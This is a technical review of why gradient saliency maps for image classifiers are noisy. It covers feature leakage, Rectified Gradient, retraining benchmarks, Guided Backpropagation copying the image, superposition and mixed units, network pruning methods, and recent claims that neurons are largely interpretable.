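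$$S=\sum_{j=1}^{5}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j-0.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_j-0.5)\big]$$

For the same image, only one gate is open, and the gradient is 1 at the third pixel and 0 everywhere else. Both networks classify every image correctly, so the leak depends on which solution training reaches.

Shah and colleagues use an earlier theorem about networks with one hidden layer and infinitely many units. If gradient descent converges in such a network, it reaches a max-margin classifier, which has the largest possible score on its least certain image for a given total size of the weights. Separate gates use the weights inefficiently. In the example, they need ten units instead of two, and the thresholds cut the score from 1 to 0.5.

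Shah and colleagues prove that, when the noise is low, some max-margin classifier has a gradient of the same nonzero size everywhere evidence can appear and zero everywhere else. The proof doesn't establish this for every max-margin classifier or for deep networks. But a trained network with 10,000 hidden units gave equal weight to all five pixels, as predicted.

The leak is a simple case of feature entanglement, because one unit responds to five pixels and the gradient flows back to all of them. It doesn't require an unfiltered feature, since the four empty pixels have no activations to pass through a gate. The map in this example also stays the same under small changes, so the leak isn't instability.

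The map is arguably right, since brightening a pixel in the null block would raise the score. Shah and colleagues accept that the effect seems natural in hindsight, but argue that a user would take the map to mean that the null block had influenced the prediction.

Other methods leaked too, including Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad at three noise levels. SmoothGrad averages out local jumps in the gradient, so they probably aren't the main cause of the leak. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values would remove the leak from the ten-pixel image, where the other pixels are zero, but the leak would remain on the lines in the null block, which aren't zero. For networks that Shah and colleagues had trained to resist adversarial changes, the saliency maps highlighted only the digit.

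*ChaosMining* (2024) compared saliency methods on images made by pasting a small CIFAR-10 picture onto either random noise or a photograph of flowers. The plain gradient usually located the small picture better than DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and a method that removes parts of the image. All the methods did better when the picture was always in the centre than when its position varied, as expected if leakage affects them. However, the networks were also more accurate with a fixed position, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leakage.

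### A network built by hand

Planting features in the data doesn't guarantee that a network uses them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images but had learned to use only the objects at the edge. A benchmark that required attribution in the centre would have marked a correct map as wrong.

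They therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network has 17 layers and reports which of several known colours covers the most pixels. To recognise a whole number $N$, it combines two steps, each of which is 0 up to some number and 1 above it:

$$I_N(v)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(v)-I_{>N}(v)\big),\qquad I_{>i}(v)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(v-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(v-i-1)\big)$$

For $N=5$, the value 5 passes the first step but not the second, which gives 1. The value 6 passes both, which gives 0. A pixel has the right colour if its red, green and blue values all match:

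$$C=\mathrm{ReLU}(I_R+I_G+I_B-2)$$

The later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel of a listed colour therefore matters equally, and the background doesn't matter at all.

Zhang and colleagues counted a map as passing if its overlap with the correct answer scored at least 0.5. Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline but passed with the true background colour, which was 20 brightness steps from black. LIME passed or failed depending on how it divided the image into patches. DeepSHAP, a combination of DeepLIFT and Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong. Grad-CAM passed for pixels that supported the class when Zhang and colleagues compared its map with a blurred version of the correct answer.

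Zhang and colleagues also tested the deletion and insertion scores that many studies use to measure faithfulness. Trained networks can react unpredictably to images unlike their training data, so they added random connections that become active when an unlisted colour appears. With these connections, the ranking of attribution methods by insertion score had a correlation of 0.02 with the correct ranking, compared with 0.42 without them. For deletion, the correlation was 0.47 with the connections and 0.61 without them. Small differences in these scores are therefore weak evidence that one method is more faithful than another.

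The hand-built network is a poor test of the plain gradient. The number detector peaks exactly at $N$, with a slope of 1 just below and −1 just above, so the gradient at a matching pixel depends on how the software defines the derivative at the peak. The gates in trained networks are unlikely to line up so precisely with the data.

### From planted features to photographs

These experiments show that attribution methods highlight pixels with no information about the class, in trained nonlinear networks as well as in linear examples. We can't infer from them how much of the noise in saliency maps of natural images has this cause. The amount of false attribution depends on experimental choices such as the strength of the distractor, the smoothness of the noise and how often the digit changes position, and nobody knows the corresponding values for ImageNet.

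A blob, a watermark or a null block is also a compact area, so a map that highlights it could look clean rather than noisy. Only the correlated noise in the two-blob images resembles a cause of specks scattered over the whole picture. The benchmarks also compare each map with a fixed answer and don't measure how much the map changes when the image changes slightly, so they provide almost no evidence about instability.

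The images in the watermark study are the closest to natural photographs, and suppression wasn't the main cause of the attribution there. But the study tracked only one planted feature, and the images' natural backgrounds may contain many unidentified suppressors.

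## Experiments that filter the backward pass

Saliency maps can highlight planted features that have no bearing on the class. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, proposed a mechanism for how the gradient reaches such features. A ReLU gate opens for any positive input, whether or not the unit responds to something relevant. An unfiltered feature is a piece of background that opens gates in every layer, so the backward pass carries gradient all the way back to it.

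A network with one object pixel $x_1$ and one background pixel $x_2$ shows how this could produce specks:

$$S=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+0.2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(20x_2)$$

At $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0.005$, the background pixel $x_2$ contributes only 0.02 to a score of 3.02. But both gates are open, so the gradient is (3, 4) and the background pixel is the brighter of the two in the saliency map.

### Background activations in a small network

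Kim and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. They expected the filters to remove most of the background, but pictures of the activations showed many active background units in every convolutional layer. They judged this by eye and didn't measure how often background units were active, or whether images with more active background units had noisier maps.

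They then tested whether the network needed these activations. They outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified images, ten per class, and gradually blocked the background activations in random order. After each step they computed the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The margin, averaged over the images and 50 random orders, stayed positive throughout.

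The network could therefore usually do without the background activations. They may still have influenced its output, because a margin can shrink a lot and stay positive, and the average margin can be positive even if the predicted class changed for some images. Object and background are also harder to separate in the higher layers. A unit in this network's last convolutional layer takes input from an area of 14 by 14 pixels, so a unit centred on the background can still respond to part of the object.

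In their other experiment, Kim and colleagues covered the upper left corner of every training image with the same 10 by 10 patch of random pixels and trained a new network. Its test accuracy was only slightly lower than the original network's (73.1% compared with 74.6%). Because the patch was identical in every image, it couldn't help the network tell the classes apart, but the saliency maps still showed nonzero gradient there. They looked only at the inner 8 by 8 pixels, because first-layer filters at the edge of the patch also overlap part of the photograph.

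This is good evidence that irrelevant pixels can receive gradient, but a constant patch is a special case. If $x_2$ is 0.3 in every training image, the classifiers $S=x_1$ and $S=x_1+5(x_2-0.3)$ give identical scores on all of them, so the training data cannot be used to distinguish the two. Yet the gradient at $x_2$ is 0 for the first and 5 for the second. Natural backgrounds vary from image to image, so a classifier with a large weight on them would make errors that training could correct.

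A constant region doesn't always attract gradient either. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the gradient maps didn't highlight the null block when the digit was always on top. Their task was much easier than CIFAR-10, which may explain the difference.

Kim and colleagues conclude that they have refuted the idea that scattered attribution reflects what the network uses. This goes further than their evidence, because neither experiment tested whether the network also relies on fine pixel patterns within the object. In the abstract of the workshop version, they propose more cautiously that noise "may occur" when irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs.

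### Noise that grows from layer to layer

The second part of the hypothesis explains why the specks can be so bright. Kim and colleagues compared gradients at successive layers of Inception V4, a large ImageNet classifier. They found that irrelevant regions often had small gradients near the output and much larger ones near the pixels, and they attribute the increase to repeated multiplication by weights in the backward pass. In a photograph of a cigarette lighter, for example, the plain gradient assigned large values to a uniform background.

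A heatmap gets noisier only if the gradient on the background grows faster than the gradient on the object. If every layer multiplied both by 1.2, both would grow about 38-fold over 20 layers, and the rescaled heatmap would look the same. The pictures suggest that the background gradient does grow faster in some images, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure the two growth rates.

### Rectified Gradient

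Their remedy is a stricter gate in the backward pass, which leaves the network itself unchanged. If $a$ is a unit's activation and $g$ is the signal that arrives from above, Rectified Gradient passes down

$$g\cdot\mathbf{1}[a\,g>\tau]$$

The product $a\,g$ estimates how much the unit contributes to the class score. The threshold $\tau$ is the $q$th percentile of these products in each layer, so some signal always passes through every layer. At the pixels, the method multiplies the remaining signal by the pixel values and sets negative results to zero. In the two-pixel network above, the products are 3 and 0.02. If only the larger one passes, the map is (3, 0).

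Kim and colleagues justify the product with an example of four units:

$$f=a_1+10a_2-100a_3+1000a_4+b$$

| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 4 | 0 | 1000 | 0 |

Suppose the rule can keep only one unit. Choosing the largest activation keeps unit 1, which contributes little. Choosing the largest gradient keeps unit 4, which is inactive and contributes nothing. Choosing the largest absolute product keeps unit 3, which counts against the class. Rectified Gradient keeps unit 2, which supports the class most. In a deeper network, the method repeats this choice at each layer, treating the score as approximately a weighted sum of the units below.

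When $\tau=0$, Rectified Gradient uses the same condition as Guided Backpropagation, because the product is positive exactly when the gate is open and the signal from above is positive. Rectified Gradient then multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the image and removes the negative values from the result.

The percentile $q$ strongly affects what the map shows. For photographs of cabbage butterflies, the maps hardly changed between $q=20$ and $q=80$. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because most activations are zero, which keeps the threshold near zero and makes the method resemble Guided Backpropagation. Between 80 and 90, the maps highlighted the butterfly along with flowers or grass. Above 95, they highlighted mainly the spots on its wings. Whether the classifier appears to use the flowers could therefore depend on $q$. Kim and colleagues used $q=98$ for their visual comparisons,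 which lets through at most about 2% of the units in a layer.

The rule also removes some suppressors, although Kim and colleagues didn't design it for them. In the lighting example, its last step sets the wall's negative values to zero, which removes the wall from the map. The object's attribution still changes with the lighting, from 10 in bright light to 5 in dim light.

### Tests of noise

Kim and colleagues measured noise on CIFAR-10 in three ways: the total attribution outside the outlined objects, the total attribution inside the random patch, and the total variation of each map (the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels). To make the comparison fairer, they kept only the strongest attributions in the other methods' maps, so that all the maps were similarly sparse.

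Rectified Gradient had the least attribution on the background and the lowest total variation. It and DeepLIFT also put little attribution on the random patch, while the other methods put noticeable amounts there. A version of Rectified Gradient that spreads the signal at max-pooling layers in proportion to the activations had the lowest total on the patch. Kim and colleagues added this option because hard thresholds made the maps look rough.

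These results show that the filter reduces noise, but a strict filter would remove most weak signals whatever their origin, so the results don't establish that unfiltered features were the main cause of the noise.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Kim and colleagues checked whether the maps found important pixels using two tests from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019). Remove-and-retrain replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every image with a constant value, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the map ranked the pixels well, accuracy should fall sharply. Keep-and-retrain replaces the lowest-ranked pixels instead, so accuracy should stay high if the ranking is good.

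*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* shows why retraining matters with an example from ImageNet. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels lowered a network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%.

Kim and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and averaged the accuracy of three new networks at each level. The remove-and-retrain score is the area under the resulting curve, which is roughly the average accuracy. The keep-and-retrain score is the area above the curve, or 1 minus the average accuracy. A lower score is better on both measures.

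| Method | Remove-and-retrain | Keep-and-retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Plain gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5428 | 0.4185 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| Rectified Gradient | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

The plain gradient did no better than a random order on either test. Hooker and colleagues likewise found that many popular methods did no better than random on several large datasets. In their tests, only VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging did better.

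Rectified Gradient had the best score on both tests, but its lead was much larger on the one that kept its highest-ranked pixels. The new networks averaged about 66% accuracy when they saw only those pixels, about 54% when they saw only its lowest-ranked pixels, and about 56% when they saw only random pixels.

Most of Rectified Gradient's small gain over the plain gradient on remove-and-retrain may come from multiplying by the pixel values. Multiplication alone improved the plain gradient's score by 0.0160, compared with 0.0183 for Rectified Gradient. On keep-and-retrain, multiplication accounts for only about a quarter of the improvement, so the filter probably contributed more there.

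Later work gives reasons to treat both scores cautiously. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution maps without using the image or the network. Such blurring can't add information about the network, but it improved the remove-and-retrain score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Junghoon Seo co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced Rectified Gradient.

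This appears to be because compact masks score better on the test. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, new networks reached 71% accuracy when half of each image's pixels were removed at random, but only 28% when a random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so the remaining pixels can largely replace scattered missing ones. This bias probably doesn't explain Rectified Gradient's lead on keep-and-retrain, where lower accuracy counts against a method.

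The shape of the mask could also bias these scores. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that a mask's shape can reveal the class. If the remaining pixels form the outline of a horse, a new network can recognise the outline even if the original network never used it. This leakage raises accuracy, which improves the keep-and-retrain score and worsens the remove-and-retrain score. Kim and colleagues didn't separate the information in the kept pixels from the information in their arrangement.

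### Maps that copy the image

The most serious objection to this kind of filter comes from research on Guided Backpropagation. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proved that in a simple convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, Guided Backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

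An example with four filters shows why. The input is a two-pixel patch, (1, 0), and the filters are (1, 2), (1, −2), (1, 3) and (1, −3). Each filter outputs 1, so all four gates are open. The next table gives the weights that connect the filters to two class scores, and the resulting maps.

| Class | Weights on the four filters | Plain gradient | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, −2, 0 | (0, −6) | (2, 0) |
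| B | 0, −2, 1, 1 | (0, 4) | (2, 0) |

The plain gradient shows that brightening the second pixel would lower class A's score and raise class B's. Guided Backpropagation drops the filters with negative weights and gives the same map for both classes, a brighter copy of the patch.

The same thing happens on average with many random filters. If a filter's gate is open, the filter points at least partly in the direction of the patch. When a method adds up these filters with only positive weights, their components along the patch accumulate and the rest cancel out. The plain gradient also includes negative weights, so the components along the patch cancel too, and the map looks like random noise.

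The small size of convolutional filters makes the image easier to recover. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels with three colour channels, Nie and colleagues calculate that at most about a thousand filters are needed for accurate recovery. In an experiment with small images, a random convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected one with 70,000 hidden units.

The proof doesn't apply directly to trained networks. Nie and colleagues argue that training makes the recovery partial, because the convolutional layers filter out patches without edges or other learned patterns. On a trained VGG-16, the Guided Backpropagation maps were much cleaner than the plain gradient maps but barely depended on the class. When a tiny adversarial perturbation made the network label a panda as a busby (a tall fur hat), the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same, while the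 plain gradient map changed a lot.

Kim and colleagues replied that Rectified Gradient avoids this problem because it filters by the product of activation and gradient, which doesn't follow the normal distribution that the proof assumes, and because its threshold varies from layer to layer. They also repeated the adversarial test with Inception V4. The Rectified Gradient maps usually changed a lot when the predicted class changed, but in some examples they hardly changed.

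The reply shows that the original proof doesn't cover Rectified Gradient, but the method might still copy the image. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) later proved a similar result for a wider group of rules that includes Rectified Gradient. The theorem applies to a network with one hidden layer and many random filters. The weights don't have to be normally distributed, as long as every direction is equally likely.

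Zheng and colleagues also tested VGG-16. Maps from Rectified Gradient and related methods resembled the image closely when the network had random weights, and less closely when it was trained. For a photograph of a bird, the trained network's maps kept the bird's edges but lost the leaves and branches. Zheng and colleagues interpret the maps as showing which information from the image reaches the decision, rather than how important each pixel is. This reading is more favourable than that of Nie and colleagues, but a clean outline of an object is still weak evidence that those pixels support the chosen class.

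### Whether the maps ignore later layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested Rectified Gradient, at the recommended setting of $q=98$, and other methods that change the backward rule. For 200 images per network, it compared each map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. Unlike the adversarial test, this comparison keeps the image and all its activations fixed.

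For Rectified Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, PatternAttribution and several versions of LRP, the two maps were almost identical, with an SSIM close to 1. Methods that depended on the class scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The methods with near-identical maps also failed the weight-randomisation check. Of the methods that modify the backward rule, only DeepLIFT passed. Sarpong and Commey list such failures as a typical risk of changing the backward rule.

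Sixt and colleagues explain part of the result with a theorem about matrices. Some versions of LRP pass down only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries. Repeated multiplication by such matrices pushes different signals towards the same direction. For example, take the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. After one multiplication they become (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a cosine similarity of 0.8. After two they become (5, 4) and (4, 5), with a similarity of 0.98, and after three the similarity is 0.997. The last layer decides which class wins, but by the time its signal reaches the pixels, it can hardly affect the pattern of the map.

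They measured this convergence by starting the backward pass from two random signals and comparing the two at each lower layer. For every modified rule except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, the similarity reached at least 0.99 in some network. The theorem doesn't cover Rectified Gradient, whose filter depends on the signal, so the case against this method rests on the measurements and the related theory of Nie and colleagues.

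Zheng and colleagues dispute part of this account, arguing that if the signals had fully converged, no change to the later layers could alter the map. But when they deleted most of the later layers' weights instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. They conclude that deleting weights disrupts the copying process, while randomising them does not. Their result changes the explanation for why the maps barely respond to the choice of class, but not the finding itself.

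This finding is stronger evidence than the adversarial test by Kim and colleagues. An adversarial perturbation changes activations throughout the network, and even small changes can alter which units are in the top 2%. The map can then change because the filter selected different units, even if the map doesn't reflect the new class. Sixt and colleagues rule this out by changing only the class.

Remove-and-retrain doesn't reveal whether a method ignores the later layers either. Sixt and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation performed similarly badly in the earlier benchmark, although only Guided Backpropagation ignores those layers. A good retraining score therefore doesn't show that a map explains the predicted class.

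### Important pixels that disappear

The multiplication by pixel values causes a separate fault. Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, placed black squares on 2,000 of 4,000 photographs and trained a network to detect the squares. The network was 99.8% accurate. The square was the only useful evidence, but Rectified Gradient gave every pixel in it an attribution of zero, because black has the value zero.

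Changing the pixel scale only changes which colour is invisible in the maps. Many ImageNet networks use values centred on zero, so middle grey becomes invisible, and the maps of great grey owls left out much of the bird. In portraits, the maps highlighted the skin around dark sunglasses instead of the glasses.

Brocki and Chung propose leaving out the final multiplication while keeping the filter in the hidden layers. This made the black squares visible and highlighted the sunglasses much better. The scores of the original Rectified Gradient may not hold for the corrected version, since some of the gain on remove-and-retrain probably came from the multiplication.

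### Stability under small perturbations

Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether Rectified Gradient makes maps more stable. In their adversarial test, tiny changes to the image change the predicted class, so they count a large change in the map as a success. A test of stability would keep the prediction fixed and treat a large change in the map as a failure. Sixt and colleagues, Brocki and Chung, and Zheng and colleagues later tested for other faults.

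The filter could make some maps less stable. Suppose the network is $S=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and the threshold lets only the unit with the larger product through. Rectified Gradient gives the map (1, 0) for the image (1.00, 0.99), but (0, 1) for the image (0.99, 1.00). The plain gradient is (1, 1) for both.

In a large network, many units near the threshold could switch in and out in this way, although the effects might partly cancel. Softened gates would avoid these jumps. But a strict filter also removes weak background signals that might otherwise fluctuate, so it could make the maps more or less stable overall.

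## Measurements of mixed features inside the network

Filters such as Rectified Gradient are based on the assumption that irrelevant background activity carries gradient back to the pixels. The entanglement explanation instead concerns what each unit responds to. In Inception v1, an early ImageNet classifier, a single neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The AI company Anthropic (2023) uses this example to explain why neurons are hard to interpret. Researchers call such units polysemantic. If one feature activates a polysemantic unit, the gradient that flows back through it may also reach pixels that matter only for another feature.

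### One unit for fur and lettering

Suppose a classifier sees two pairs of pixels, one on a dog and one on the wall behind it. A fur detector $F$ measures the contrast within the first pair, a lettering detector $L$ measures the contrast within the second, and a unit $U$ in the next layer adds them up:

$$F=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(2(x_1-x_2)\big),\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(3(x_3-x_4)-0.1\big),\qquad U=\mathrm{ReLU}(F+L)$$

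Let the dog score be $U$. A contrast of 0.5 in the fur gives $F=1$. The wall has no lettering, but its slightly uneven surface has a contrast of 0.05, which gives $L=0.05$. The score is 1.05, and more than 95% of it comes from the fur. But all three gates are open, so the gradient is (2, −2, 3, −3), and the wall is brighter than the fur in the saliency map.

On a perfectly even wall, the gate of $L$ would be shut and the gradient would be (2, −2, 0, 0). A mixed unit therefore misleads the map here only if the lettering detector is also slightly active, which makes the wall's texture an unfiltered feature. In the ten-pixel example, feature leakage occurred without such activity because the unit took its inputs directly from the pixels.

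Mixing limits what the later layers can learn. If $F$ and $L$ reached the dog score separately, training could set the weight on $L$ to zero. With only $U$ available, the score can't depend on the fur without also depending on the lettering.

### More features than units

The leading explanation for mixed units is superposition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a way to represent many sparse features in fewer dimensions, using directions that aren't at right angles, and notes that this only works if the network tolerates some interference. Sparse features are rarely present at the same time, so they seldom interfere with each other.

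For example, two units can hold three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If the features have strengths $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, a later unit can read off the first one as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_1-\tfrac12v_2-\tfrac12v_3\big)$$

When only one feature is present, this reading is exactly right and equals $v_1$ for the first feature and 0 for either of the others. But when only the first is present, the slopes are (1, −½, −½), so the backward pass sends half-strength signals towards the detectors of the two absent features.

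With more features, there are more leaks, but each is smaller. The last hidden layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 units. If it stored 10,000 features in random directions, two features would typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or 0.02. The combined leaks to all the other features would be about $\sqrt{10000/2048}$, or 2.2, times as large as the slope for the intended feature. If shut gates blocked nine tenths of the leaks, the rest would combine to about 0.7 times that slope. Leaks with random signs, spread over many detectors, could look like specks. However, nobody knows how many features a real classifier stores, and training may find less harmful directions than random ones.

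A mixed unit doesn't prove superposition either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that units can also become mixed when a network has spare capacity, or when its features lie at right angles to each other but not along the units. Suppose fur adds (1, 1) to a pair of units and lettering adds (1, −1). Both units respond to both features, but half their sum equals the strength of the fur, regardless of the lettering. If no gate intervenes, a score based on that sum leaks no gradient to the lettering. Counting mixed units therefore doesn't measure how much gradient leaks to distracting features.

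*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) reports a neuron in a vision-language model that responds to squares and circles but hardly to a triangle, and treats this as strong evidence of superposition. The neuron might instead respond to something that squares and circles have in common.

### Splitting a unit without changing the classifier

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) looked for mixed channels in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A channel is a unit repeated at every position in the image. One channel near the output responded to both digital clocks and cauliflower. To check whether it was detecting a pattern shared by both, they compared which channels in the layer below mattered for each class. The two lists had a cosine similarity of 0.47, just under the 0.5 cut-off below which they called a channel mixed.

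They then replaced each mixed channel with two channels, one per concept, plus a third that corrects for any double counting. On average, the two concept channels responded to their own concept at 114% and 125% of the original strength, and slightly negatively to the other concept. The three channels together recover the original activation exactly, so the classifier's output doesn't change. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) achieves a similar exact split without class labels, in models including DINOv2, a large vision transformer.

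Such a split can't clean up a gradient saliency map, because two networks that give the same score for every image also have the same gradient. In the fur example, replacing $U$ with two units that carry $F$ and $L$ separately would leave the score at $F+L$ and the wall just as bright in the map. The specks disappear only if the dog score stops depending on the lettering detector. Entanglement can therefore cause noise only by affecting the function the network computes. A method that applies its own rule at each unit, such as Rectified Gradient, might give a different map after the split, even though the classifier is the same.

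### Pruning the network for one image

Pruning removes parts of the network, so it does change the function. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) estimate how much the output would change without each activation $n_i$:

$$\left|\,n_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial n_i}\right|$$

The PruneGrad method sets the lowest activations to zero and then takes the gradient of the pruned network. In the fur example, the activations are 1 for $F$ and 0.05 for $L$. Removing $L$ lowers the score by less than 5% and changes the map from (2, −2, 3, −3) to (2, −2, 0, 0).

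About 70% of ResNet-50's activations could be removed when the output was allowed to change by 15% on average. Roughly half could be removed without changing the output at all, presumably because most of those gates were already shut. A shut gate passes no gradient, so the change in the maps probably comes from removing the other 20%.

Khakzar and colleagues claim that pruning turns the gradient from a measure of "local (noisy)" importance into one of global importance, which is how much the output would change if a feature were absent. Before pruning, the maps highlighted many areas of the background. In remove-and-retrain tests, the pixels highlighted after pruning mattered more than those highlighted before, although pruning 95% of the activations made the results worse again.

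The word "global" is too strong. In the saturated one-input network from Sundararajan and colleagues, the hidden unit is inactive, so pruning it changes nothing and the gradient stays at zero. Remove-and-retrain is also an unreliable test, since Song and colleagues improved its scores just by blurring. Khakzar and colleagues found that the pixels highlighted by Rectified Gradient were unimportant in this test, while Kim and colleagues had found the opposite.

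Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023), in *SPADE*, prune weights instead of activations. They first make altered copies of the image by cropping it, changing its colours and masking random sections. They run these copies through the network and record the inputs $X$ and outputs $Y$ of every layer. For each layer, they then look for new weights $\tilde W$, most of them zero, that reproduce the outputs as closely as possible:

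$$\min_{\tilde W}\ \|\tilde W X-Y\|^2$$

Any attribution method can then explain the pruned network. The most precise version takes about 16 minutes per image, and a faster one takes about 3 seconds when it handles images in batches.

The SPADE paper tested its method on a ResNet-50 with planted triggers. Each emoji was pasted onto 400 training images, which were relabelled with the class assigned to that emoji, and the network was trained further. In one example, the network then classified a fox as a goose because of a heart emoji, but the saliency map without pruning highlighted large parts of the fox. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that a random pixel of the emoji ranks higher in the saliency map than a random pixel elsewhere, averaged over 111 test images. The last column is for a comparison network whose final layer was retrained so that each class depends on very few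 units.

| Method | Original network | SPADE | Sparse final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 87.9 | 96.2 | 88.1 |
| Gradient times input | 85.4 | 95.1 | 85.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 89.6 | 96.1 | 89.9 |
| LRP | 90.8 | 99.2 | 94.0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 95.7 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Covering patches | 88.3 | 95.4 | 87.8 |

SPADE improved all ten methods that Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested, and raised the average score from 91.0 to 96.6. The gain for the plain gradient is large, but an emoji is a crisp, prominent object, so a method may find it without reflecting the classifier's reasons. Guided Backpropagation scored 95.7 even without pruning, although its maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. For each attribution method, they also separately chose the share of weights to remove from each layer, usually by maximising this same score.

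They therefore ran the faster version on ordinary photographs as well. The plain gradient's insertion score rose from 29.9 to 34.3, and its deletion score improved from 15.0 to 12.4. LIME got worse on both. These tests measure the original network's confidence, so the plain gradient's improvement suggests that the pruned network's map also contains information about the original network.

There is also a little evidence about stability. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues found that adding noise to the images changed the gradients inside each layer less when they used SPADE. This result is for the hidden layers, so it doesn't establish how much steadier the pixel maps became.

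### Why pruning can't identify the cause

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues conjecture that SPADE works because it removes the connections behind a unit's irrelevant meanings. They support this with a small network that labels points as positive if they lie in either of two circles. When they searched for the input that most activates the output unit, the search always ended near the centre of the larger circle. After they pruned the network for a point in the smaller circle, the search led to the smaller circle instead. Pruning can therefore separate two meanings of one unit, but this experiment didn't involve saliency maps. They acknowledge that the conjecture needs more evidence.

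The fur example shows why better maps can't supply that evidence. Pruning removes $L$ because it contributes little for this image, and it would do the same if the lettering detector had its own connection to the dog score and no unit were mixed. The maps before and after pruning would be identical in the two networks, so they can't show whether pruning undid entanglement or removed an unfiltered feature.

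SPADE improved the results for covering patches by 7 points, even though this method uses no gradient. The pruned network apparently responds less than the original when something covers the rest of the image. Some of the attribution that SPADE removes may therefore have accurately described the original network.

To tell the causes apart, one would have to measure how mixed each unit is before pruning. One could then compare how the map changes when only the weak background inputs of single-meaning units are removed and when only the unused inputs of mixed units are removed.

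### Evidence that units are less mixed than assumed

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the main examples of superposition. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find some of those examples. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the new explanation for the neuron that responds to cats and cars is that it detects a V shape common to both.

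In the original Inception v1, an image classifier, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data, and found that 99 to 100% of those neurons were now easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Those with fewer neurons used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated things.

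The other figures are for language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main role when their positive and negative activations are counted separately. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that most neurons in the related model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have one dominant role, although some are "genuinely polysemantic".

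Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, found that a neuron in a language model contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This finding concerns what neurons add to the output, not what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A gradient map depends on what activates a unit, so a similar unit in an image classifier could still send gradient to two unrelated sets of pixels.

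These claims are disputed. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called it interesting but not a significant update. Cammarata also calls it a working hypothesis. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

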